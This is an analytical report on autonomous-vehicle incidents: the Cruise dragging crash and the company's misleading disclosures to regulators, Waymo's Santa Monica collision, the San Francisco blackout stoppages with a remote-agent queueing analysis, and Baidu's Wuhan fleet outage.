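*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report's scattered figures into one timeline. Times in the table start from the moment Cruise's car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event | Speed of Cruise's car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
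| −5.3 s | She leaves the car's lane and enters the next one | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in front of Cruise's car | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
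| 3.8 s | A wheel slips | Moving |
| Within 5 s | Remote agents connect | Moving |
| 5.8 s | The car detects a fault and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good | 0 |

The software had tracked the pedestrian for half a minute. It correctly predicted that she would leave the Cruise car's lane in time, so the car sped up while she was still in front of it. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that could bring them together, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's route and did not consider that the Nissan might hit her.

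Exponent's own figures suggest that Cruise's car could have avoided the second collision if it had reacted when the Nissan struck the pedestrian, although Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even then. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact, and the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that command would have been needed. When the Nissan hit her, Cruise's car was about 23 metres from where it would hit her. Braking at 6 m/s², it could have stopped in about 5 metres, plus the distance it travelled during the short delay before the brakes responded.

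A human driver would have had a much smaller margin. Exponent assumed people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and concluded that a reasonable driver probably couldn't have avoided the pedestrian. But at the speeds in the table, a driver who saw the first collision, reacted in 2 seconds and braked at 6 m/s² would have stopped about 2 metres before reaching her. A driver who took 3 seconds to react would have hit her before braking.

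### How the car misjudged the impact

Cruise's collision detector combined signals from several sources and registered a possible collision when they passed a threshold. It then estimated how serious the collision was, partly from what the car hit and which side of the car took the impact. It classified objects as either large objects, such as motor vehicles, or vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. It treated anything it couldn't identify as a vulnerable road user.

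The estimate determined what the car did next. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over in many cases and stay where it was in others. A frontal impact with the pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop, while a side impact led the car to pull over.

The detector located the impact using the positions of nearby objects just before the collision. The pedestrian was so low and so close to the front bumper that the laser scanners could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

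The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the first mistake.

The software had also stopped classifying the pedestrian as a person shortly before the impact. Exponent found that this did not affect the decision to move, because the detector treated every unidentified object as a vulnerable road user. Cruise's design therefore allowed the car to hit something it treated as a person, classify the impact as a side collision, and drive off without waiting for anyone to check.

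### What the sensors registered during the dragging

Once the car began to move, several of its sensors picked up signs of the person underneath. The left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which made the left front wheel slip and triggered the traction control.

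Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the car's health monitors had little to detect until its wheels began to turn at different speeds. A growing mismatch between the speed of the left rear wheel and that of the others put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for driving with a detected failure, which triggered a stop. Exponent calls the stop immediate, but Koopman points out that the car slowed gradually, and it took 3 seconds to come to rest.

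A check for mechanical trouble stopped the car and ended the dragging, but the software never determined that a person was underneath. Without that stop, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating.

### What the remote agents saw

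Cruise's remote agents were contractors in Arizona. Within seconds of the impact, the car sent them a three-second video of the collision, and they had live video and audio within five seconds. One agent later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing bumps. Another saw the car already pulling over.

These descriptions come from notes a Cruise employee wrote more than a week later. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either agent. The first description doesn't quite fit Exponent's reconstruction, in which the pedestrian landed face down on the road before the car hit her.

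The agents had almost no chance to prevent the dragging. The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, less than the delay on a typical remote connection, and the software didn't request their permission. If they connected 5 seconds after the impact, the car had already been dragging the pedestrian for about 3 seconds, and it began its final stop less than a second later. The car had started to pull over before the agents connected, so their rating of the collision can't have caused the pull-over. An explanation that Cruise staff prepared the morning after the crash had linked the pull-over to remote staff rating the collision "minor".

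### The recall

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. The company said that with the update, the car would have stayed still in the October collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the version on the regulator's standard form, does not explain how the new software works. The field for the cause of the defect contains "NR", for "not reported".

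Cruise's claim is plausible, since engineers could replay the recorded data through the new software. But the claim covers only that collision. A person could end up under a car in other ways, such as by falling from a bicycle beside it, and the filing doesn't explain how the updated software would handle those cases.

### Hold still or clear the lane?

Moving out of traffic after a crash lowers the risk of a second collision and leaves room for ambulances. In the months before the crash, the city and the press had criticised Cruise for cars that stopped in the street and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may also have influenced the design.

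Koopman says that after a crash, the car should not move until there is no doubt about where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath it. He also recommends that the car wait briefly for a remote agent after any detected collision, even if this holds up traffic.

A car can apply part of this rule without a camera or sensor underneath. Cruise's software had tracked a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds, lost track of her when she was a few feet away, and then detected an impact. If it had treated a missing pedestrian as someone who might be under the car, it would have stayed still.

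The car also needs a safe default when its information is poor. Cruise's detector had very little data on where the pedestrian was, but it still classified the collision as a side impact, which allowed the car to move. A more cautious detector would classify a collision as frontal unless it had good evidence otherwise. This would cause more needless stops, because a car that had only hit a traffic cone might block a lane until an agent responded.

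The risk of waiting in the lane after a crash depends on the road. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, like the one in San Francisco, a minute's wait will usually do little harm. On a freeway it could cause a much worse crash, but the car is also far more likely to have hit another vehicle. A reasonable rule would be to hold still after hitting anything that might be a person, and to leave the lane after hitting a vehicle if the car can still steer and brake. If the car hits a person on a freeway, neither holding still nor leaving the lane is safe.

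Waiting for an agent helps only if the agent can see more than the software has recognised. In San Francisco an agent could, because the side camera showed the pedestrian's legs. Neither the software nor the agent can rule out a person completely hidden under the car, so the car should stay where it is until somebody at the scene has looked underneath.

### The Santa Monica collision

A Waymo car faced an easier version of this choice on 23 January 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

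At about 8:30 a.m., a 9-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with only minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately.

A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. This sequence is much closer to Koopman's advice than the one in San Francisco.

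It also differs from Waymo's written statement to Senator Markey the following month that its cars are supposed to pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed it. In Santa Monica, the car moved to the kerb only after an agent gave it directions. The software may have a separate rule for pedestrians, or the agent may have acted before the car could pull over by itself. The NTSB's account does not establish which happened, or give the time between the impact and the 911 call.

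The case is also a weak test of whether a Waymo car would detect somebody underneath it, because the girl got up and walked away in daylight and it was clear where she was. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA's separate investigation includes Waymo's response after the impact, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

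### The steps after a crash

The steps in this table draw on Koopman's recommendations, Cruise's response plan and Waymo's letter to the senator.

| Step | Cruise, San Francisco | Waymo, Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the collision | Detected it but got the location wrong | Car braked and stopped; method of detection not given |
| Hold or move | Moved after 0.05 seconds | Stopped in lane, moved later on an agent's directions |
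| Contact riders | No riders on board | No riders on board |
| Call emergency services | A bystander called; no sign that Cruise did | A remote agent called |
| Preserve data | Cruise took the car back and copied its data | Investigators have video from the car and a school camera |
| Ground the car or fleet | Fleet kept running for three weeks | Car waited for police; no fleet pause mentioned |

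The Waymo column is based on preliminary information from the NTSB. The Cruise column is based on work by the company's lawyers and consultants, and on Koopman's reading of it. Only Waymo itself describes other parts of its procedure, including its collision alerts and the work of its Event Response Team. Because both cars were empty, neither crash shows how well a company looks after riders.

The bystander alerted San Francisco's emergency dispatchers about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they had to tell the remote agents several times to keep the car still. Koopman argues that agents should call emergency services whenever they have reason to suspect an injury, which would have been easy here because they had seen the collision.

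Information also moved slowly inside Cruise. Twenty minutes after the crash, the company still rated it as minor, and it took two hours to raise the rating to the most serious level. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. But most of the company did not learn about the dragging until 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, when an engineer worked it out from data in the Arizona centre and posted a message.

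Cruise had a response plan with four phases: identify the incident and mobilise staff, stabilise the scene, assess what happened and what to do next, and recover over the following weeks. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned the plan because it was "too manually intensive". Instead, more than 200 people joined and left the online "war room". Koopman recommends regular practice and a script for what remote agents must report to the people managing the response, with injuries first.

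The handling of evidence was also a problem. Police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. This left the main evidence with the company under investigation. A full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the car's other data.

### What Cruise told regulators

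By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise planned to play the full video in meetings with officials that day and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems interrupted the video in several meetings, and in most of them nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

At the meeting with NHTSA, the video kept cutting out before the part where the car moved again. Someone then remarked that the last thing anyone would want is to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about who said this first, and the remark probably referred to the rescue, but nobody from Cruise corrected the impression that the car had stayed still. NHTSA received the full video a few hours later.

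Cruise's written reports were worse, because their omissions can't be blamed on an internet connection. NHTSA requires reports to cover what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal drafted the first report without knowing about the dragging, and senior staff approved it. In the second, a week later, Cruise claimed that there were no updates. Only the third, a month after the crash, included the dragging. Cruise also told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, and kept saying so after its leaders knew this was false.

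California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV, and did not interview any regulators.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. That finding looks weaker since Cruise admitted in November 2024 that it had given NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

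Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and placed it under closer oversight for at least two years. California's utilities commission collected its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024).

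These penalties total about $2.1 million. The injured woman received more than $8 million, according to a press report cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). After the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, as reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (Axios, 2024).

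### When to ground a fleet

On the afternoon after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it had a quick software fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning a very rare combination of events.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out how rare this kind of collision was. On 26 October, two days after the DMV's suspension, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It then paused all its driverless cars.

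The estimate gives Vogt's decision some support. Cruise's cars had driven little more than 5 million miles in total, so a second such collision within three weeks was unlikely. But Vogt and West did not have the estimate when they decided, and every car was running the same software. Koopman argues that a company should stop its fleet after any major event, and that doing so might also have earned Cruise some credibility with regulators.

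Cruise could also have considered a narrower restriction, such as keeping every car still after an impact until a remote agent released it. That would have dealt with the known danger while keeping the service running, but stopped cars would have blocked lanes more often.

The rarity of a defect is a weaker reason to keep cars running during an investigation when the fleet is larger. Waymo's cars were driving 4 million miles a week in early 2026. At that mileage, a defect with Cruise's estimated rate would cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 2.5 to 25 weeks, so another could happen during a three-week investigation if the cars kept running.

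## Two fleet-wide stoppages, in San Francisco and Wuhan

Cruise took more than three weeks to pause its whole fleet, but in San Francisco in December 2025 and Wuhan in March 2026, large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic within a few hours. Their companies had to deal with cars that were already blocking the road.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, police directed traffic at some intersections, and the city advised residents to stay home. The times below come from Waymo (2026), the company's answer to questions from California's utilities commission.

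| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | First traffic lights fail; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote agents rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking and returning its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

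Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area that had lost power. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of nearly two per car. The commission defines a stoppage event as one in which a car stands still for 120 seconds or more and can't proceed without outside help.

Waymo says the count may include cars held up by congestion or by another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed an agent. The count also leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes and gives an hour-long stop the same weight as a two-minute one.

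Waymo gave no durations when the commission asked how long the stoppages lasted. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes by definition, so together they total at least 53 hours. Waymo also didn't say how long it took to answer requests, only that the delay was longer than typical.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of these cars may have needed an agent's help first, because a car also drives itself after an agent has answered its request for help. In the remaining cases people had to fetch the car, though some of these cars were already parked out of the way. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 such retrievals. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

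SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is almost twice as many as Waymo had in the area, so the figure is probably the number of stops.

### Why the cars asked about a rule they already knew

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They drove through more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But some cars first sent an agent a request for confirmation. Waymo introduced these checks early in its driverless service, out of caution, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts.

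A driverless car has good reasons to be careful at a dark signal. The light may be working but hidden by glare or a lorry, and cross traffic with a green light won't expect to slow down. Even when the power is out, some human drivers don't follow the four-way-stop rule, and a police officer may be directing traffic. When a small fleet meets one dark signal, checking takes an agent a few seconds. But by December 2025 Waymo had hundreds of cars in San Francisco and was still using the checking rule from its early days.

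Waymo later told Senator Markey that its cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers. But according to the filing, a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark signal waits until an agent has dealt with the request. Both statements can be true if dark signals produce only a small share of requests on an ordinary day. That share jumps in a blackout, so the everyday average is a poor guide to how many agents the cars will need.

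### When questions arrive faster than answers

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple test for overload. The load on a team of agents is

*a* = *λS*

where *λ* is the rate at which requests arrive and *S* is the average time an agent spends on one. The result is the number of agents that the requests would keep busy all the time. If *a* is larger than the number of agents available, the backlog grows for as long as the requests keep coming at that rate.

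The figures below are assumptions, apart from the number of cars. The 70 agents match Waymo's worldwide staffing in February 2026.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cars | 829, all running at once |
| Requests | 12 an hour from each car |
| Time per request | 30 seconds |
| Agents free | 70 |

The cars send 9,948 requests an hour, enough to keep about 83 agents busy. Seventy agents can answer only 8,400 an hour, so the backlog grows by about 26 requests a minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and the end of service, more than 1,400 requests would be waiting.

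That is impossible with 829 cars if each one has a single question open at a time. A car waiting for an answer doesn't drive on to the next dark signal and ask again, so the queue slows down its own growth. A better model has each car driving for five minutes, asking a question, waiting, getting an answer and driving on. When all the agents are busy, the average wait settles at

*W* = *NS*/*c* − *D* − *S*

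where *N* is the number of cars, *c* the number of agents and *D* the driving time between questions. With the assumptions above, each car gets an answer every 355 seconds. It spends 300 of them driving and 30 with an agent, which leaves a wait of 25 seconds.

A 25-second wait is too short to cause a two-minute stop. But the wait rises sharply if agents need longer for each request, as they might in a gridlocked city. Koopman estimated that understanding a chaotic scene would take 45 seconds to a minute.

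| Time per request | Load if every car kept asking 12 times an hour | Average wait | Cars waiting for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 83 agents | 25 s | 59 |
| 45 s | 124 agents | 3 min 8 s | 292 |
| 60 s | 166 agents | 5 min 51 s | 409 |

Doubling the handling time makes the wait 14 times as long, and nearly half the fleet is then standing in the queue.

The 829 cars were not all on the road at once, and the filing doesn't give the peak number. With 500 cars and 30 seconds per request, the load is 50, which 70 agents can handle. With 500 cars and 60 seconds per request, the average wait is a little over a minute. Assuming 70 free agents is generous, though, because Waymo's agents also serve its other cities and some handle collisions. If only 50 were free, the 829 cars would wait nearly three minutes even at 30 seconds per request.

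Waymo's count of dark signals suggests that the cars asked less often than in this example. If all 7,000 crossings had happened within one hour and each had required one 30-second answer, they would have kept only about 58 agents busy. The backlog therefore probably had other causes too, such as slower answers, fewer free agents, repeated requests, or questions about the gridlock itself. Waymo hasn't published the numbers needed to tell how much each of these contributed.

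### Why a bigger pool didn't protect the fleet

Call centres have used formulas of this kind since the early twentieth century, when the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked them out for telephone exchanges. A common rule for staffing a service with random arrivals is

*c* ≈ *a* + *b*√*a*

where *b* sets how rarely callers should have to wait. With *b* = 1.5, a load of 4 requires 7 agents, or 75% more than the load itself. A load of 49 requires 60, or only 22% more. One large pool for many cities therefore needs fewer people than separate teams, because a busy moment in Phoenix usually coincides with a quiet one somewhere else.

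The rule assumes that cars request help for unrelated reasons. During a blackout, hundreds of them request it for the same reason, and a 25% rise in load uses up a margin of 11 agents that would be ample for ordinary variation. A shared pool is efficient because it keeps proportionally fewer spare agents, but that also leaves it less able to absorb such a surge.

Waiting times give little warning of this. In Erlang's model, when 70 agents handle 30-second requests, callers wait about one second on average at a load of 63 and about 26 seconds at a load of 69. A manager who watches only the delay won't see a problem until shortly before the agents are overloaded, so it is better to monitor the rate of incoming requests.

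Waymo has published a headcount, but it doesn't appear to have published the load it plans for or how long a car should wait. It has also asked the utilities commission not to set response times for its rider support line, a related service. It argues that staffing and response times vary as fleets grow and the cars become able to handle more by themselves. That is a fair objection to a fixed staffing ratio but a weaker one to a limit on waiting, which a company could meet with more staff, better software or fewer cars.

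Hiring more agents is also an expensive way to prepare for a rare event, because most of the agents needed for a citywide blackout would be idle nearly every day. Reducing the number of questions cars send to agents works faster than hiring, and so does Zoox's plan to withdraw cars when its agents get too busy.

### Cars that block other cars

Some of the delay may have come from the order in which agents answered requests. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* soon after the blackout that the industry's methods for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate when demand exceeds capacity. He argued that a poor method can make delays grow well beyond what a shortage of agents alone would cause. He said he was speculating about Waymo's case.

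Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. If an agent responds to the third car in a line first, that car can't move until agents have responded to the two in front, and by then the scene may have changed enough that it has to send another request. If a fifth of all responses were wasted this way, 70 agents would do the useful work of 56. Smith points out that agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult when the software treats every car as an independent case.

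Smith also suggests that Level 3 may be a better label than Level 4 for a car that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver wouldn't. But Level 3 is an awkward fit, because it requires a person ready to take over the driving, and Waymo's agents can't do that in an intersection. His stronger proposal, which he has pressed for four years, is that J3016 set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, so that not every stationary car would qualify.

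### The hotline and the hearing

On 2 March 2026, city supervisors questioned Waymo about the blackout. By then San Francisco had a more serious account of its effects than Waymo had given in its filing, where the company declined to speculate about first responders' experience. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

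Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials said Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to emergency services and city staff. SFCTA's summary doesn't explain how requests from cars could delay the hotline. If the same people handle both, a small separate team for the hotline would prevent such delays at little cost.

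Waymo apologised and agreed with the city that first responders do too much of the work of removing disabled cars. But its representatives would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic, what the ratio of remote agents to cars was, or when Waymo would have more capacity to respond. The refusal to give the ratio is odd, since Waymo had disclosed its worldwide headcount in February.

### When to call the cars in

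Koopman told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not cope with so many cars needing help at once. He said the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

By Waymo's account, the problems began at about 5 p.m., so following his advice would have gained up to 55 minutes. Earlier signs included traffic lights failing from noon and power cuts disrupting Waymo's own buildings from 3 p.m. In Waymo's defence, the cars coped for the first five hours, and withdrawing a fleet every time a few signals fail would make the service unreliable.

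Suspending rides also doesn't clear the streets. An empty car still has to go somewhere, and on its way to a depot it may reach more dark traffic signals and send more requests for help. Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back in waves, which reduces the number of cars sending requests at the same time. This would probably have worked better at 4 p.m., when the cars could still get prompt answers.

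### What Waymo changed

The main change is that Waymo can now mark a region as being in a blackout, so cars there can rely more on their own detection of dark signals and send fewer requests for help. The company also has an internal fleet-level alert that responds within minutes to a sudden rise in requests about dead signals, which is the right quantity to monitor. At the hearing, Waymo said it had also increased training for hotline staff and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

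These measures match the failure well, but the evidence for them is Waymo's own description, with no test results. The blackout marker also creates a risk, because marking the wrong area, or forgetting to remove the marker when the power returns, affects every car in that area. A car that crosses without asking must also be able to follow a police officer's hand signals by itself.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

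Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, has its largest operation in Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that at 8:57 p.m., police there began receiving calls about cars blocking the roads. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

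Other counts range from 80 to about 200. The size of the fleet is also uncertain. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), from a Hong Kong news site, gives about 400 cars, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, gives more than 1,000. The share of the fleet that stopped may therefore be anywhere from less than a tenth to half. If the larger fleet figure is right, most of the cars kept running, and whatever failed did not affect the whole fleet.

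The best account of how long the Wuhan stoppage lasted comes from a passenger, Lu Guanggu. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that Lu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

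Lu's car eventually drove itself to the shoulder. He still stayed inside because he didn't know where he could walk to, according to *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, an article from the Hong Kong news site HK01. Police and an Apollo Go employee reached him at about 11 p.m. Another passenger, a Ms Zhou, got a message from her car that it had a problem and that she shouldn't open the door. The car kept driving for more than ten minutes before stopping on an elevated road, where a passing traffic officer helped her leave. Apollo Go still charged her for the trip.

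A third passenger had an easier time. His car stalled just after setting off, and its screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, and somebody answered within seconds, blamed a network fault, and told him he could get out. *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site FintecDaily, repeats this account. The emergency line therefore still worked for at least some cars, but it may have had more callers than staff, as in San Francisco.

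Nobody has published how long the outage lasted across the city, or how long a typical car stood still.

The police reported no injuries, but accounts of collisions conflict. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, says there were no accidents. Wang describes videos of other vehicles that had rear-ended stopped robotaxis, and Carscoops (2026) reports several collisions. The videos make it likely that some collisions happened, but there is no reliable count.

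### Three explanations for the stop

The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary finding, which does not identify a specific cause. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation. By early September Baidu had still not explained the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, presents this as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a minimal risk strategy, which stopped the cars where they were. The recorded message about a network issue fits this explanation. Lu's car was also able to drive to the shoulder later, which it probably could not have done with a broken driving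 system.

An industry insider quoted in the Chinese press suggested that an unexpected event had triggered the cars' safety self-check. That event could have been a lost connection.

The third explanation, from an unnamed source cited by Carscoops, is that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, from the Taiwanese news site NOWnews, attributes the same claim to reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters and calls it a preliminary finding of the investigation. The final report was due by the end of May. No official has publicly confirmed the claim, and it doesn't explain, for example, why anyone would want a car to collect data while stopped on an elevated road.

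Each possible cause calls for a different repair. If the connection failed, the cars need to handle losing it better. If the self-check was too sensitive, engineers need to change its thresholds. If somebody sent a command, Baidu needs to control who can send it and to how many cars. Other companies can't learn much from the outage while the cause is secret.

### How one failure stops a hundred cars

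All three explanations describe a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables many vehicles at once. Suppose instead that each of 400 cars independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. One car would then stop every two and a half hours on average, and the chance of 100 stopping in the same hour would be practically zero. If 100 cars do stop in the same hour, they almost certainly share a cause.

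Average reliability figures, such as stops per mile, are the same whether a hundred cars each stop once on different days or all stop on one evening. A few recovery crews can handle the stops if they are spread over many days, but a hundred stops in one evening require a hundred crews, and traffic jams slow down the crews that are available.

A backup data connection helps much less when a single fault can disable both connections. Suppose a car has two connections, each unavailable one time in 1,000. If they fail independently, the car loses both one time in a million. But if 5% of each connection's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a crash of a server they share, the car loses both about one time in 20,000, or 50 times as often. Adding a third mobile network would hardly help, because it would depend on the same server.

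The San Francisco stoppage during the blackout also had a common cause, though the failure was harder to foresee. Each car's decision to ask for confirmation and wait was reasonable by itself. But the cars shared a confirmation rule and a pool of agents, and the power cut made both a weakness at the same time.

Onboard monitors can't detect a fleet-wide stoppage, because each car checks only itself. Somebody has to count stopped cars across the fleet and react when the number rises above normal. Lu heard nothing about a fault for half an hour, which suggests that Baidu either detected the stoppage late or had no quick way to tell its passengers.

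### Stopping in lane on an elevated road

It makes sense for a car that loses its connection to end its trip, since it can no longer get remote help. It can stop safely in its lane on a quiet street, but an elevated road lacks almost every feature that makes this acceptable.

First, traffic is faster. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 27 metres from 40 km/h and about 75 metres from 80 km/h. If the vehicle in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary robotaxi 40 metres ahead, the driver at 40 km/h can stop in time, but the driver at 80 km/h hits the robotaxi at about 73 km/h.

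The danger also lasts longer. If a car stands for two hours in a lane used by 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 2,000 drivers have to notice it, and one inattentive driver is enough to cause a crash. Lu described large trucks passing fast on both sides of him. The doors opened, but with no pavement to step onto, leaving the car could be more dangerous than staying in it. Rescuers have to approach by the same road, through the queue the car has created.

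Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over. Lu's car eventually reached the shoulder, so there was room to pull over on at least his stretch of road. According to Wang, it moved only after the in-car SOS system had responded. The car may have needed an instruction from the operations centre, or it may just have regained its connection. If the cars did need an instruction, those that lost their connection could not pull over until it returned.

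A better fallback would let the car keep driving for a short time without a connection, at reduced speed if necessary, until it had left the elevated section or reached a shoulder. This carries some risk, because the car couldn't get remote help with anything unusual on the way. But if its sensors and software are working properly, a few more minutes of normal driving are safer than two hours stopped in a traffic lane.

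A draft of China's mandatory safety standard for driving systems, completed on 16 June, takes a similar approach. According to the 凤凰网 column, the draft requires a driving system to handle the situation on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The column doesn't say whether stopping in lane would still be acceptable, which was the central issue in Wuhan.

### How the Chinese authorities responded

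Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan on 1 April. In mid-April, three ministries told officials from cities with driverless vehicles in a video conference to carry out inspections and strengthen supervision, according to heise online's *Chinese authorities issue no new robotaxi licenses for now*. Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, also names the internet regulator and reports a meeting with eight companies.

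The authorities also stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to another city, but they could keep running their existing cars. Two of Baidu's competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, said their services were operating normally.

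The freeze on all companies treats a fleet-wide stop as a possible industry-wide weakness, which is sensible if the cause was a lost connection, since every company's cars depend on one. The freeze looks less justified if a Baidu engineer sent a bad command, although other companies may have similar commands. The authorities presumably know the cause.

The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that the review ended in late June and that authorities gradually began issuing permits again in July. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Since early July, Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside.

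By 3 August, passengers could again book rides in three districts of Wuhan, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes a cautious restart on simpler suburban roads, away from the crowded centre. In one of the districts, the app accepted bookings but no car came for a long time.

### Too many questions, or no answer at all

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Citywide power cut | Undisclosed "system failure" |
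| Scale | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | At least 100 cars |
| What the cars shared | A confirmation rule and a pool of agents | Probably a central system or a command from it |
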